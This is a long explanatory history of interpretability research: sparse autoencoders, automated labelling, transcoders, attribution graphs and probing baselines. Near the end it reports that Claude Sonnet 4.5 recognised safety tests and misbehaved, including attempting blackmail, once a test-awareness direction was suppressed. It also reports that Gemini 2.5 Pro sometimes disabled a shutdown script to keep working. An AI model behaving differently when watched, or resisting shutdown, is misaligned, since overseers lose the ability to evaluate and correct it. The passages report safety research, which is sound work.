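Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number they could watch to tell whether training was working, as most machine-learning researchers can, but did not find one. They tried measuring the total information in the dictionary and its activations, but this didn't track how interpretable the features seemed. Instead, they judged each run by reading features, checking how often features fired, measuring the reconstruction error and practising on toy models where they knew the right answer. They admit that some features looked meaningless until they examined them more closely, so a hasty reader could have rejected a good dictionary.

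Dead features were a constant problem. A feature that stops firing receives no gradient through the ReLU, so training can't revive it, and it wastes a place in the dictionary. In 2023, researchers addressed this by resampling. At intervals, they found features that had not fired for many steps and reset their encoder weights to match activations that the dictionary was reconstructing badly. Gorton found that it also seemed to help to draw more training examples from image positions with large activations, since most positions are dull background. Even so, about two thirds of the features in the largest Claude dictionary were dead.

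By 2024 some of the judgment had become routine. Templeton and colleagues found that, at a fixed sparsity penalty, dictionaries with lower training loss tended to have more interpretable features. They could therefore use small runs to predict the best number of features and training steps for a given amount of computing. They also changed the penalty by multiplying each activation by the length of its decoder direction. Without this change, if directions can have any length, training can reduce the penalty simply by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

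Newer designs changed how the encoder selects active features, largely to avoid shrinkage. Suppose the encoder calculates values of 5, 0.4 and −1 for three features. An ordinary ReLU keeps both 5 and 0.4. A TopK dictionary keeps only the k largest values, so with k = 1 it keeps only the 5. It needs no sparsity penalty, and the user can set the number of active features directly instead of tuning λ. A JumpReLU dictionary learns a threshold for each feature and leaves any value above it unchanged, so a threshold of 1 would also keep only the 5. Gated dictionaries calculate separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, so the pressure towards sparsity need not reduce the strength.

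These designs made some of the techniques of 2023 obsolete, and public collections of dictionaries let most users skip the rest. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the insides of models, hosts Joseph Bloom's dictionaries for every layer of GPT-2 small's residual stream. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection covers all layers of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, with tens of millions of features, according to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). OpenAI released code and an interactive viewer alongside a dictionary study that found 16 million features in GPT-4. Willison describes trying the viewer in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*.

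Users of these collections don't have to store billions of activations or revive dead features. Neuronpedia also does some of the analysis that Bricken and colleagues had to set up for themselves. Its page for a feature lists the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses and the neurons it resembles most. But users have to accept the choices of whoever trained the dictionary. The dictionary behind that page has 24,576 features and a context length of 128 tokens, so it may be a poor guide to how the model handles a long document. Studying a model or layer that no collection covers still requires someone who can train a dictionary.

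### Labels written by a model

A dictionary with millions of features is useless if a person has to read every one. The solution came from work on neurons. Nick Cammarata, who had sorted hundreds of images by hand for the curve study, had the initial idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, then did so for all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the procedure:

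1. GPT-4 reads five passages of 64 tokens that strongly activate the neuron, with each activation rounded to a whole number from 0 to 10, and writes a short explanation.
2. Given only the explanation, a model predicts the neuron's activation at each token of some test passages.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A perfect prediction scores 1.

Scores depend heavily on the choice of test passages. Most neurons rarely fire on random text, so random passages are a difficult test. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which mix the passages that activate the neuron most strongly with random ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) notes that each of these scores uses ten passages, five of each kind.

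People often say the study explained about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons, meaning the roughly 5,200 with a top-and-random score above 0.7. This is consistent with a comparison by Atkinson and Feucht (2024) in *Automated Interpretability*, where a score of 0.718 was higher than those of about 98.5% of neurons. Just over 1,000 neurons, or 0.33%, scored above 0.8. The average score was 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024).

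The other 98.3% of neurons may still have clear meanings, because the figure measures how well one pipeline in 2023 could explain each neuron with one short description. A correlation of 0.7 means that the predictions account for about half of the variation in the neuron's activations on those ten passages. A neuron can score below 0.7 because it is polysemantic, because GPT-4 wrote a poor explanation, or because GPT-4 predicted badly from a good one. OpenAI reported that human explanations scored higher than GPT-4's, and that asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its explanation raised the scores.

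The cutoff is also lenient in some ways. Half of the test passages are those that activate the neuron most strongly, so an explanation can score well without covering weaker activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* examined 300 of the highest-scoring explanations and tested whether each neuron fired on all the text its explanation described and on nothing else. The average F1 score, which penalises both kinds of error and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.56. Interventions on the neurons also had little of the effect the explanations implied. Many of the successes may have been easy cases. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), most of the thousand best-scoring neurons are in the first few layers. OpenAI itself found most of the well-explained neurons uninteresting.

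One experiment by Bills and colleagues suggested that the choice of unit was part of the problem. They started from random directions in layer 10, then alternated between asking GPT-4 to explain a direction and adjusting the direction to fit the explanation better. The resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for that layer's neurons. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the procedure optimised the score, whereas SAE training doesn't use GPT-4's explanations or their scores.

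Bricken and colleagues adapted the labelling method for dictionary features and changed the test by taking half of the examples from across the whole range of activation, so a label that fitted only the extremes would score badly. Labelling costs then fell quickly. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

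Researchers also began to automate the follow-up work. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an agent for studying image models that can generate and edit pictures to test its hypotheses about a neuron, much as the curve researchers drew their own curves. *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts a polysemantic neuron's top examples into groups and labels each group separately, so one sentence doesn't have to cover several meanings.

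Anyone can now request a label with a click on Neuronpedia, whose *oai_token-act-pair* option is a modified version of the 2023 method. For the first neuron in GPT-2 small, the site shows two labels that users obtained this way. GPT-4 Turbo's label is "words that indicate personal names or locations", while GPT-5's refers to a specific basketball player and to repeated numerals. The page shows no score for either label, so visitors have to read the examples to judge which fits better.

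## 2024 to 2025: transcoders and attribution graphs

Sparse autoencoders gave researchers millions of labelled features but did not show how one feature leads to another. Tracing such a connection usually means following it through an MLP block, where the 2021 approach of reading weights had already failed.

### Why SAE features were awkward for circuits

An SAE feature usually spreads across many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Suppose an early feature has activation z and feeds a neuron that computes ReLU(z + c), where c is the rest of the neuron's input. If c is 1, raising z from 2 to 3 raises the neuron's activation by 1. If c is −10, the same change has no effect. The feature's influence therefore depends on the rest of the prompt, and a later feature may depend on thousands of such neurons.

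In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. Patching on one prompt might show that this feature activates another feature after the MLP block, but it wouldn't show whether English surnames would also activate that later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, accepted this limit and studied one task at a time. They trained SAEs throughout Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and treated each feature as a part of the model they could patch. They also kept an "error node" for whatever each SAE failed to reconstruct, so that features and errors still added up to the original activations. They used attribution patching to estimate the effect of every node. Using a single gradient underestimated effects in the earliest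 layers, so they averaged gradients at ten points between the two inputs.

On subject-verb agreement, feature circuits of fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to recover half. This comparison favors the features because their circuits include error nodes, each of which is an entire vector, while a neuron is a single number. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

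Software picked the nodes, but people still had to work out what each one did. One circuit handled sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does". To keep annotation manageable, the researchers set a high threshold that left only 86 nodes. They could explain the resulting circuit, but its faithfulness was 0.21, meaning it accounted for only about a fifth of the behaviour.

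Marks and colleagues also found a practical use for human judgment. They trained a profession classifier on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then reviewed the features it used and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the share of outputs that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

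### Reading weights through an MLP block

A transcoder imitates the whole MLP block, whereas an SAE only describes activations at one point. If x is the block's input, eᵢ and dᵢ are the input and output weights of feature i, and bᵢ and b_d are biases, then

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

TC(x) = b_d + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training works as for an SAE, except that the target is now the block's output. The original neurons drop out of the calculation. Only the residual stream, which adds things up, lies on the direct route from feature i in one layer to feature j in a later one. The direct contribution of i to the total arriving at j is therefore

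fᵢ(x) (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The first factor depends on the prompt, and the second is fixed once training ends. For example, if dᵢ is (2, 1) and eⱼ is (0.5, −0.2), the fixed weight is 0.8. Feature i then contributes 4 to feature j on a prompt where feature i has activation 5, and nothing when it is inactive. A researcher can answer the surname question without running any prompts by listing the earlier features with the largest fixed weights into j.

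Multiplying eⱼ by the embedding matrix shows how strongly each token in the vocabulary directly excites the feature, as it did for neurons in 2021. For one feature in GPT-2 small's first layer, the top tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski".

Dunefsky and colleagues tested this way of reading weights on randomly chosen features in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They tried to work out what each feature responded to without seeing any text, using only weights, activations and index numbers for the prompts. On one prompt, feature 355 received input from a semicolon at the current token, a year just before it, a surname before that and an opening bracket further back. The researchers guessed that it fires on semicolons in citations, as in "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and its top examples confirmed this. Researchers usually base a feature's label on its top examples, but here the guess came first,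 so the examples could have contradicted it. Many first-layer features respond to a single token, so knowing which ones are active nearly reveals the text. In six of the case studies, the researchers ruled out using that information as well.

Transcoder features were about as easy to interpret as SAE features. Raters who didn't know which were which found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

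### The "greater-than" comparison

GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. Hanna and colleagues had already studied the neurons in layer 10 that help it do this, so Dunefsky and colleagues could compare neurons and transcoder features on the same block. They used 100 prompts, one for each two-digit starting year, and ranked neurons and features by how much their activations varied. They then kept only the top k, set the rest to zero, and measured how strongly the model still preferred later years to earlier ones.

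With fewer than 24 units, the features did better than neurons. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance because it raised the scores of all years about equally. Without it, a handful of features recovered most of the original performance, while it took many more neurons to do as well. Even the full transcoder did not perform as well as the original block.

The transcoder has a real advantage for small circuits, but the researchers removed the bad feature only after seeing the damage it did. Setting units to zero may also favour the transcoder, because its features are usually zero already. Its features were easier to describe, since each of the most important ones fires on a range of starting years and raises the scores of later years.

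### From Dallas to Austin

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic combined these ideas in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

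**Training a cross-layer transcoder.** The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features. Each takes its input from the residual stream at one layer but can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_{k→ℓ} a_k

Here a_k holds the activations of the features in layer k, W_{k→ℓ} holds their output weights for layer ℓ, and ŷ_ℓ is the approximation of that layer's MLP output. Letting features contribute directly to later layers makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features in layer 1. The merging can also hide real steps. In the ordinary transcoder graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other, but the cross-layer graph lacked this interaction.

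The researchers build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's output for that of every MLP block. In an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They had chosen prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so that easy words would not inflate the figure. Even so, the replacement's top prediction differs half the time, which makes it a poor guide to the original's answer on any particular prompt.

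They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. It adds back the transcoder's errors at every layer and token as error nodes, and reuses the original run's attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream. Its output for the Dallas prompt matches Haiku's exactly because it is built to, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

**Computing the edges.** With these parts frozen, the direct effect of feature s on feature t is

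A_{s→t} = a_s w_{s→t}

where a_s is the activation of s. The weight w_{s→t} adds up every route from the output weights of s to the input weights of t, through the residual stream and through the matrices that determine what attention heads copy. It is the transcoder formula again, extended to routes between tokens. In principle the part that goes straight through the residual stream applies to every prompt. With millions of features, however, many of the largest weights connect features that never fire together, so Ameisen and colleagues mostly studied one prompt at a time.

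Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the software prunes the graph. It scales the absolute values of the edges into each node so that they add up to 1, then adds up each node's influence along every route to the output. Suppose "Texas" supplies 40% of the input to "Austin", "Dallas" supplies another 10% directly, and "Dallas" also supplies half the input to "Texas". The total influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. By default, the software keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. Pruning typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. The researchers chose the thresholds by hand to keep the graphs readable.

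A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes. The researchers named features based on the text that activates them, the tokens they promote and their neighbours in the graph. They sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. They then grouped features with similar roles into "supernodes". For example, one feature responds to law and government in Texas, but only the Texas part matters on this prompt, so they put it in the "Texas" group. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering and found that "no automated method was sufficient" for all the groupings they needed.

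The resulting diagram has one path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "capital" to "say a capital", and both lead to "say Austin". "Dallas" features also promote "Austin" directly, so Haiku seems to use both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

**Steering.** To test the diagram, Lindsey and colleagues changed groups of features in Haiku itself. They had settled the names and groups before the test. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it give answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

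Some of these tests were almost bound to succeed, because when attention is frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is a fixed weight, and steering largely repeats the calculation behind the edge. Effects several steps away and changes in the answer are better evidence. The researchers also often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values, and they usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. The Sacramento result is still strong evidence, because the diagram predicted a specific wrong answer.

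| Step | New or inherited in 2025 | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse substitute for MLP blocks | Inherited from Dunefsky and colleagues; new in using features that write to several layers | Software, with settings chosen by people |
| Error nodes | Inherited from Marks and colleagues | Software |
| Frozen attention | Inherited from the 2021 work on attention-only models | Software |
| Edge weights | Inherited from Dunefsky and colleagues, extended to cross-layer features | Software |
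| Pruning by influence over all routes | New; earlier transcoder work kept the strongest paths one step at a time | Software |
| Naming features | Inherited from work on neurons and SAEs | People |
| Supernodes | Partly new; Marks and colleagues had grouped features to summarise circuits | People |
| Steering | Inherited idea, with a new procedure to avoid counting a cross-layer feature's effect twice | People designed the tests and software ran them |

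### How often a graph was informative

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes captured only a small part of what the model did. On an obfuscated request for malware, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace the source of the refusal.

Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs more systematically on 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. But when they compared whole internal states after a disturbance, the local replacement model differed more from the original over successive layers. The graphs therefore predict effects in nearby layers better than effects in distant ones.

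When the method worked, its results could contradict the researchers' expectations. In one poem, features for "rabbit" were active before Haiku began the line, and suppressing them changed how the line ended. The researchers had expected Haiku to choose a rhyme only at the end of a line. They found similar planned words in about half the poems they investigated.

Reading an attribution graph is itself a skill. Lindsey and colleagues write that the interface takes time to learn. A trained user can find key mechanisms in under ten minutes, and usually needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture.

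Naming features remained the weak point, even for experts. While studying how Haiku adds two-digit numbers, Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled several features from their text examples. They thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, when it detected a number ending in 6 added to one ending in 9. They discovered the mistakes by plotting each feature's activation on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Researchers had earlier tested curve detectors in much the same way, using drawings of curves in every orientation. Few other subjects allow such a complete test, so labels such as "harmful request" may be wrong in similar ways without anyone noticing.

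### What freezing attention left out

An attribution graph built with frozen attention shows what a head copies but not why it attends to one token rather than another. For example, Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph showed only that the first "Sally" promoted the second. The 2021 method had explained why an induction head attends to that token, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their result might be seen as "a kind of regression". Multiple-choice questions had the same problem. The graph linked the answer B to the letter B in the question, but not to the fact that B was correct.

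Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, restored the missing half four months later. If SAE features describe the residual stream at both tokens, the attention score before the softmax becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ(current) fⱼ(earlier) (dᵢᵀ W_QK dⱼ)

leaving out bias and error terms. This is the 2021 formula with features in place of words. The researchers call the terms QK attributions and list the largest ones.

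The researchers also needed to know which heads carried each edge. The number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. They avoided this by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and connecting only neighbouring layers. This let them analyse attention as before, but they lost the main advantage of transcoders. Without transcoders, effects through MLP blocks are no longer linear, and the edges may hold only for one prompt.

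In the "Sally" example, the heads that carry the name forward respond to features for names of aunts and uncles, and also to names in general. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features at "Sally", only in the calculation of where those heads attend, Haiku stopped repeating the name and suggested generic aunts' names. They had to do this in 3 to 10% of the model's heads. They suspected that if they changed fewer, other heads would compensate, which is the "Hydra effect" from the patching studies.

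For multiple-choice questions, QK attributions confirmed an earlier guess that some heads attend to a "correct answer" feature. They also showed that when Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attends to "banana" if the stated colour is right, and another set attends to it if the colour is wrong. Unexpectedly, the model doesn't seem to work out the colour first and then compare. Kamath and colleagues noticed that the eigenvalues of W_QK tend to be positive in the first set and negative in the second, so eigenvalues, which Elhage and colleagues had used as a summary statistic to find copying heads, proved useful again.

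QK attributions don't fully explain attention, because softmax makes tokens compete. A head may attend to one token because something suppresses another token's score, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. The method was still in use in 2026, when work in the Transformer Circuits Thread applied it to an induction head that links rhyming words, such as "gleam" and "dream", instead of identical ones.

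### Open tools and replications

Other researchers could soon make attribution graphs without building the software themselves. The open library *circuit-tracer* computes a graph from a model and its transcoders, displays it for annotation and lets the user change features. When Anthropic announced the library, it invited outsiders to study graphs that its own researchers had not yet analysed.

*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reported replications by researchers from five organisations. By then, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. The graph for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, also showed a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, along with shortcuts. A later study repeated the analysis with neurons.

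The replications also exposed limits. Goodfire returned to the "greater-than" task with cross-layer transcoders and found many features that respond only to a narrow range of starting years. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help the model choose a later year. These results differed somewhat from the original account based on neurons, and the features are probably narrow because the transcoder was trained to be sparse. Similarly, other work had found that models represent numbers on a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs show tables of separate cases, so a transcoder can preserve a model's answers while breaking up the geometry that produces them.

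The idea of a replacement model also spread to image models. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) built one from SAE features and annotated about 6,600 of them by hand. They found curve detectors and checked them with the kind of circular tuning plot used in 2020. Averaged over circuit sizes, feature circuits in one model scored 94.1% for faithfulness and neuron circuits scored 61.4%. The researchers left attention out entirely to keep the circuits small enough to read.

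### Automating the names and groups

By 2026 software computed, pruned and displayed the graphs, so the slowest step was deciding what the nodes meant. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) group features by how they respond to a set of related prompts. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group units that respond to the same input tokens and raise or lower the same outputs, then have language models describe each group. They argue that the text immediately around a strong activation is often not enough to explain a unit. In Llama 3.1 8B, the previous eight tokens explained neurons well only in the first three layers.

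Arora and colleagues scored each description by how well a language model could use it to predict a group's behaviour on questions about state capitals. Human and automatic descriptions of what activates a group did about equally well, with average correlations of 0.78 and 0.77. Automatic descriptions of what a group promotes did better than human ones, with 0.81 against 0.65. However, the software had an advantage because it generated several descriptions and kept the one with the best score. A person still chose the number of groups.

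Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler method. They had GPT-5 mini describe each feature in a Gemma 2 2B graph and then sort the descriptions into named groups, at a cost of about 5 to 60 cents per graph. On 100 questions about state and national capitals, this method found the intermediate place, such as Texas, 97 times. It missed the relevant features twice, and the remaining graph didn't contain any. Amplifying the groups it found made the correct answer more likely, and suppressing them made it less likely.

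They also compared the automatic groups with human ones on 15 graphs. Given a group's description, a language model picked out the one member among ten features 67% of the time for human groups and at least 81% of the time for automatic ones. This test measures how similar a group's members appear, which wasn't quite the human annotators' goal. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately grouped features by their role on a prompt, even when some also responded to unrelated things.

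The program ignores where features sit in the network and how they influence one another, though people often find a mechanism by working backwards from the output. Its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure in arithmetic, where human experts had also made mistakes. Patel and colleagues also had it annotate 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia and had another model choose the most interesting. They reviewed ten by hand and found two worth presenting. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and river features were already active although the sentence had not mentioned water.

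## 2025 to 2026: simple baselines, verbal readouts and AI agents

Researchers had mostly judged sparse dictionaries by how well they reconstructed activations, or by comparing them with neurons and other dictionaries. In 2025 several groups tested sparse dictionaries on practical tasks, such as detecting a topic in a text, and found that they usually did worse than methods that needed much less compute.

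### Detecting and steering with simple methods

The cheapest method needs two sets of texts, one that contains a concept and one that doesn't. A researcher averages the model's activations over each set and subtracts one average from the other:

w = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋)

The result, w, is a direction in the model's activity. To detect the concept in a new text, the researcher measures how far the activations point along w. To steer the model towards the concept, they add a multiple of w to the residual stream. A linear probe also uses a direction, but finds it by training a classifier on the two sets.

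In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared both methods with Gemma Scope SAEs at two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. They tested 500 concepts at each layer, taken from the labels of the SAEs' own features. This should have helped the SAEs, because each concept had a matching feature. The other methods had 144 training examples per concept. The test texts included hard cases, such as a related word used in a sense that had nothing to do with the concept.

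To evaluate steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, one each for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a response rated 0 on any of them scored 0 overall.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model, or prompting the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
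| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Much of the gap in detection came from bad labels. With the same dictionaries, choosing features by example instead of by label raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words did almost as well, which suggests that many of the answers could be found from vocabulary alone.

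The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but steered worse than the SAEs. So anyone who finds a direction that tracks a concept still has to test what happens when they change it. Wu and colleagues also trained a single direction for both tasks at once, and it scored 0.938 on detection and 0.543 on steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that the comparison had been unfair to SAEs. They labelled features with tags from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it fired often in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. SAEs then came close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but still did worse than prompting. However, before the test they had discarded features that seemed unlikely to steer well and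 kept only the 50 best matches. Their result shows that some features steer well, but someone who needs a particular concept may not find a good feature for it.

### One more method in the toolkit

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at detection, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks ranging from spotting ungrammatical sentences to recognising front-page headlines. The team imagined a researcher who tries five standard kinds of probe on a task and keeps whichever does best on validation data. They then added probes built from SAE features to the options and checked whether the researcher's pick did better on new data.

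With plenty of training data, the researcher would have picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks. Average performance fell slightly, so on balance the SAE probes did worse on new data than the probes they replaced. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, but they found no consistent benefit with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or test data that differed from the training data.

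A feature for the phrase "living room" identified English sentences containing it almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature did not fire on the French phrase, a limit that was not clear from its label.

An earlier study at Anthropic had found SAE probes slightly ahead. Its SAE probes used each feature's strongest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues made the same change, SAE probes won on 19.6% of tasks instead of 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% once they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine information across tokens. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. Newer SAE designs had reduced that error but brought no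 statistically significant improvement in the probing study.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training examples. Linear probes again did better than SAEs, and in 2025 the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

### Dictionaries of random networks

Researchers had discredited some gradient-based maps of image models by showing that they hardly depended on what the model had learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same check to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and made copies with random numbers in place of the trained weights. They trained SAEs on both and had a language model label 100 features from each. They scored each label by having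 the language model judge whether highlighted words in a text were the ones that activated the feature.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. A random network has learned nothing, but it still gives a word the same starting vector wherever it occurs, so a dictionary can pick out that word and produce a feature that is easy to label. When the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, the scores fell to about chance.

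The features still differed in a way the labelling scores missed. In later layers of the trained networks, features responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random networks usually stayed tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues first called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Their later title, which is about the metrics' failure, fits the evidence better. A high average score is weak evidence that a dictionary has found anything the model learned, but it doesn't show that the dictionary has failed.

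In 2025, Paulo and Belrose reported that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learn different features. Some features are stable, such as an Arabic script feature that Bricken and colleagues found again in a second transformer. But a researcher with only one SAE can't tell which of its features another would also learn.

### What dictionaries were still good for

All the tests of detection and steering gave the researcher a concept to look for, but SAEs are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) concluded that SAEs are good at finding unexpected things, but that someone with a clear target should build a dataset for it. The team also regretted spending much of 2024 measuring reconstruction and sparsity, which taught them little about whether SAEs were useful.

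Their best example came from Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, who were using SAEs to study why models make up facts. They found features that seemed to fire on people and things the model knew about, and others that fired on those it didn't. Changing these features could make a model invent an answer instead of saying it didn't know, or refuse a simple question. The search for the features had not involved refusals, so the effect on refusals was good evidence that the features represented what they seemed to.

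Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience with a standard grammar dataset. An SAE feature for ungrammatical text kept firing on sentences that the dataset labelled as correct, and many of those sentences turned out to be ungrammatical. An ordinary probe could also find these errors, so the discovery didn't require an SAE, but the single feature was more accurate than the probe on the mislabelled sentences.

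### What beginners had to learn

Nanda's guides for newcomers are a rough record of which skills people thought worth learning. The guides from December 2022 and January 2023, before *Towards Monosemanticity* made SAEs popular, concentrated on patching, the mathematics of transformers and coding with TransformerLens.

By September 2025 Nanda considered four techniques essential: patching, linear probes, top examples and SAEs. Beginners needed to know how to use an SAE in their own code but not how to train one. Steering vectors and direct logit attribution were optional, and he did not list reading a model's weights.

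Top examples and patching therefore outlasted several changes of tools, while direct logit attribution, central in 2021, became optional. In about two years, training SAEs went from a research problem to something beginners could skip. Linear probes date from 2016, before any of the main tools in this history, and were still hard to beat in the 2025 tests.

Nanda recommended at most a month on the basics, then several weeks of small projects of one to five days each. The slowest skill to learn was "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, and Nanda advised beginners not to worry about it at first. If this is right, someone returning to the field could relearn the techniques quickly but would need much longer to learn to choose good problems.

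### The pragmatic turn

DeepMind's team had once hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks. In December 2025 it announced that it would choose problems for their importance to the safety of advanced AI, try the simplest methods first and measure progress on tasks with a checkable result. The team argued that interpretability researchers were well suited to this work even when it involved no interpretability. It named five strengths:

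- working directly with a model's internals;
- investigating one puzzling behaviour in depth;
- forming and testing hypotheses when nobody knows the right answer;
- finding the main factors behind a particular response;
- discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

In the main example, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in safety tests, but it had also become good at recognising them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

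Subtracting the direction is simple, but choosing the contrast and ruling out side effects is harder, as it is in patching. The direction might also have carried something related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but calls it an important possibility to check. Lindsey's team also found several directions that stopped the model mentioning tests without making it more likely to attempt blackmail, so a model that no longer mentions a test may still recognise it.

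In another case, researchers studied a model's behaviour by reading its written reasoning, without using its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. Its reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers made clear that shutdown came first, it always complied.

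These examples show that interpretability researchers can do useful safety work, but not that they do it better than other people. The team says that a scientific approach is hardly unique to interpretability. The evidence also comes from a small group of people. Nanda wrote the guides, leads the DeepMind team and was a senior author of the probing study. Other groups did the work on *AxBench* and random networks, so the evidence against SAEs is more independent than the evidence that interpretability skills transfer.

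Critics worried that an emphasis on tasks would crowd out attempts to understand how models work. The researcher Richard Ngo argued in a reply to Google DeepMind that major discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Defenders of the emphasis on tasks replied that most progress comes in smaller steps. The DeepMind team agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought too many were already doing so.

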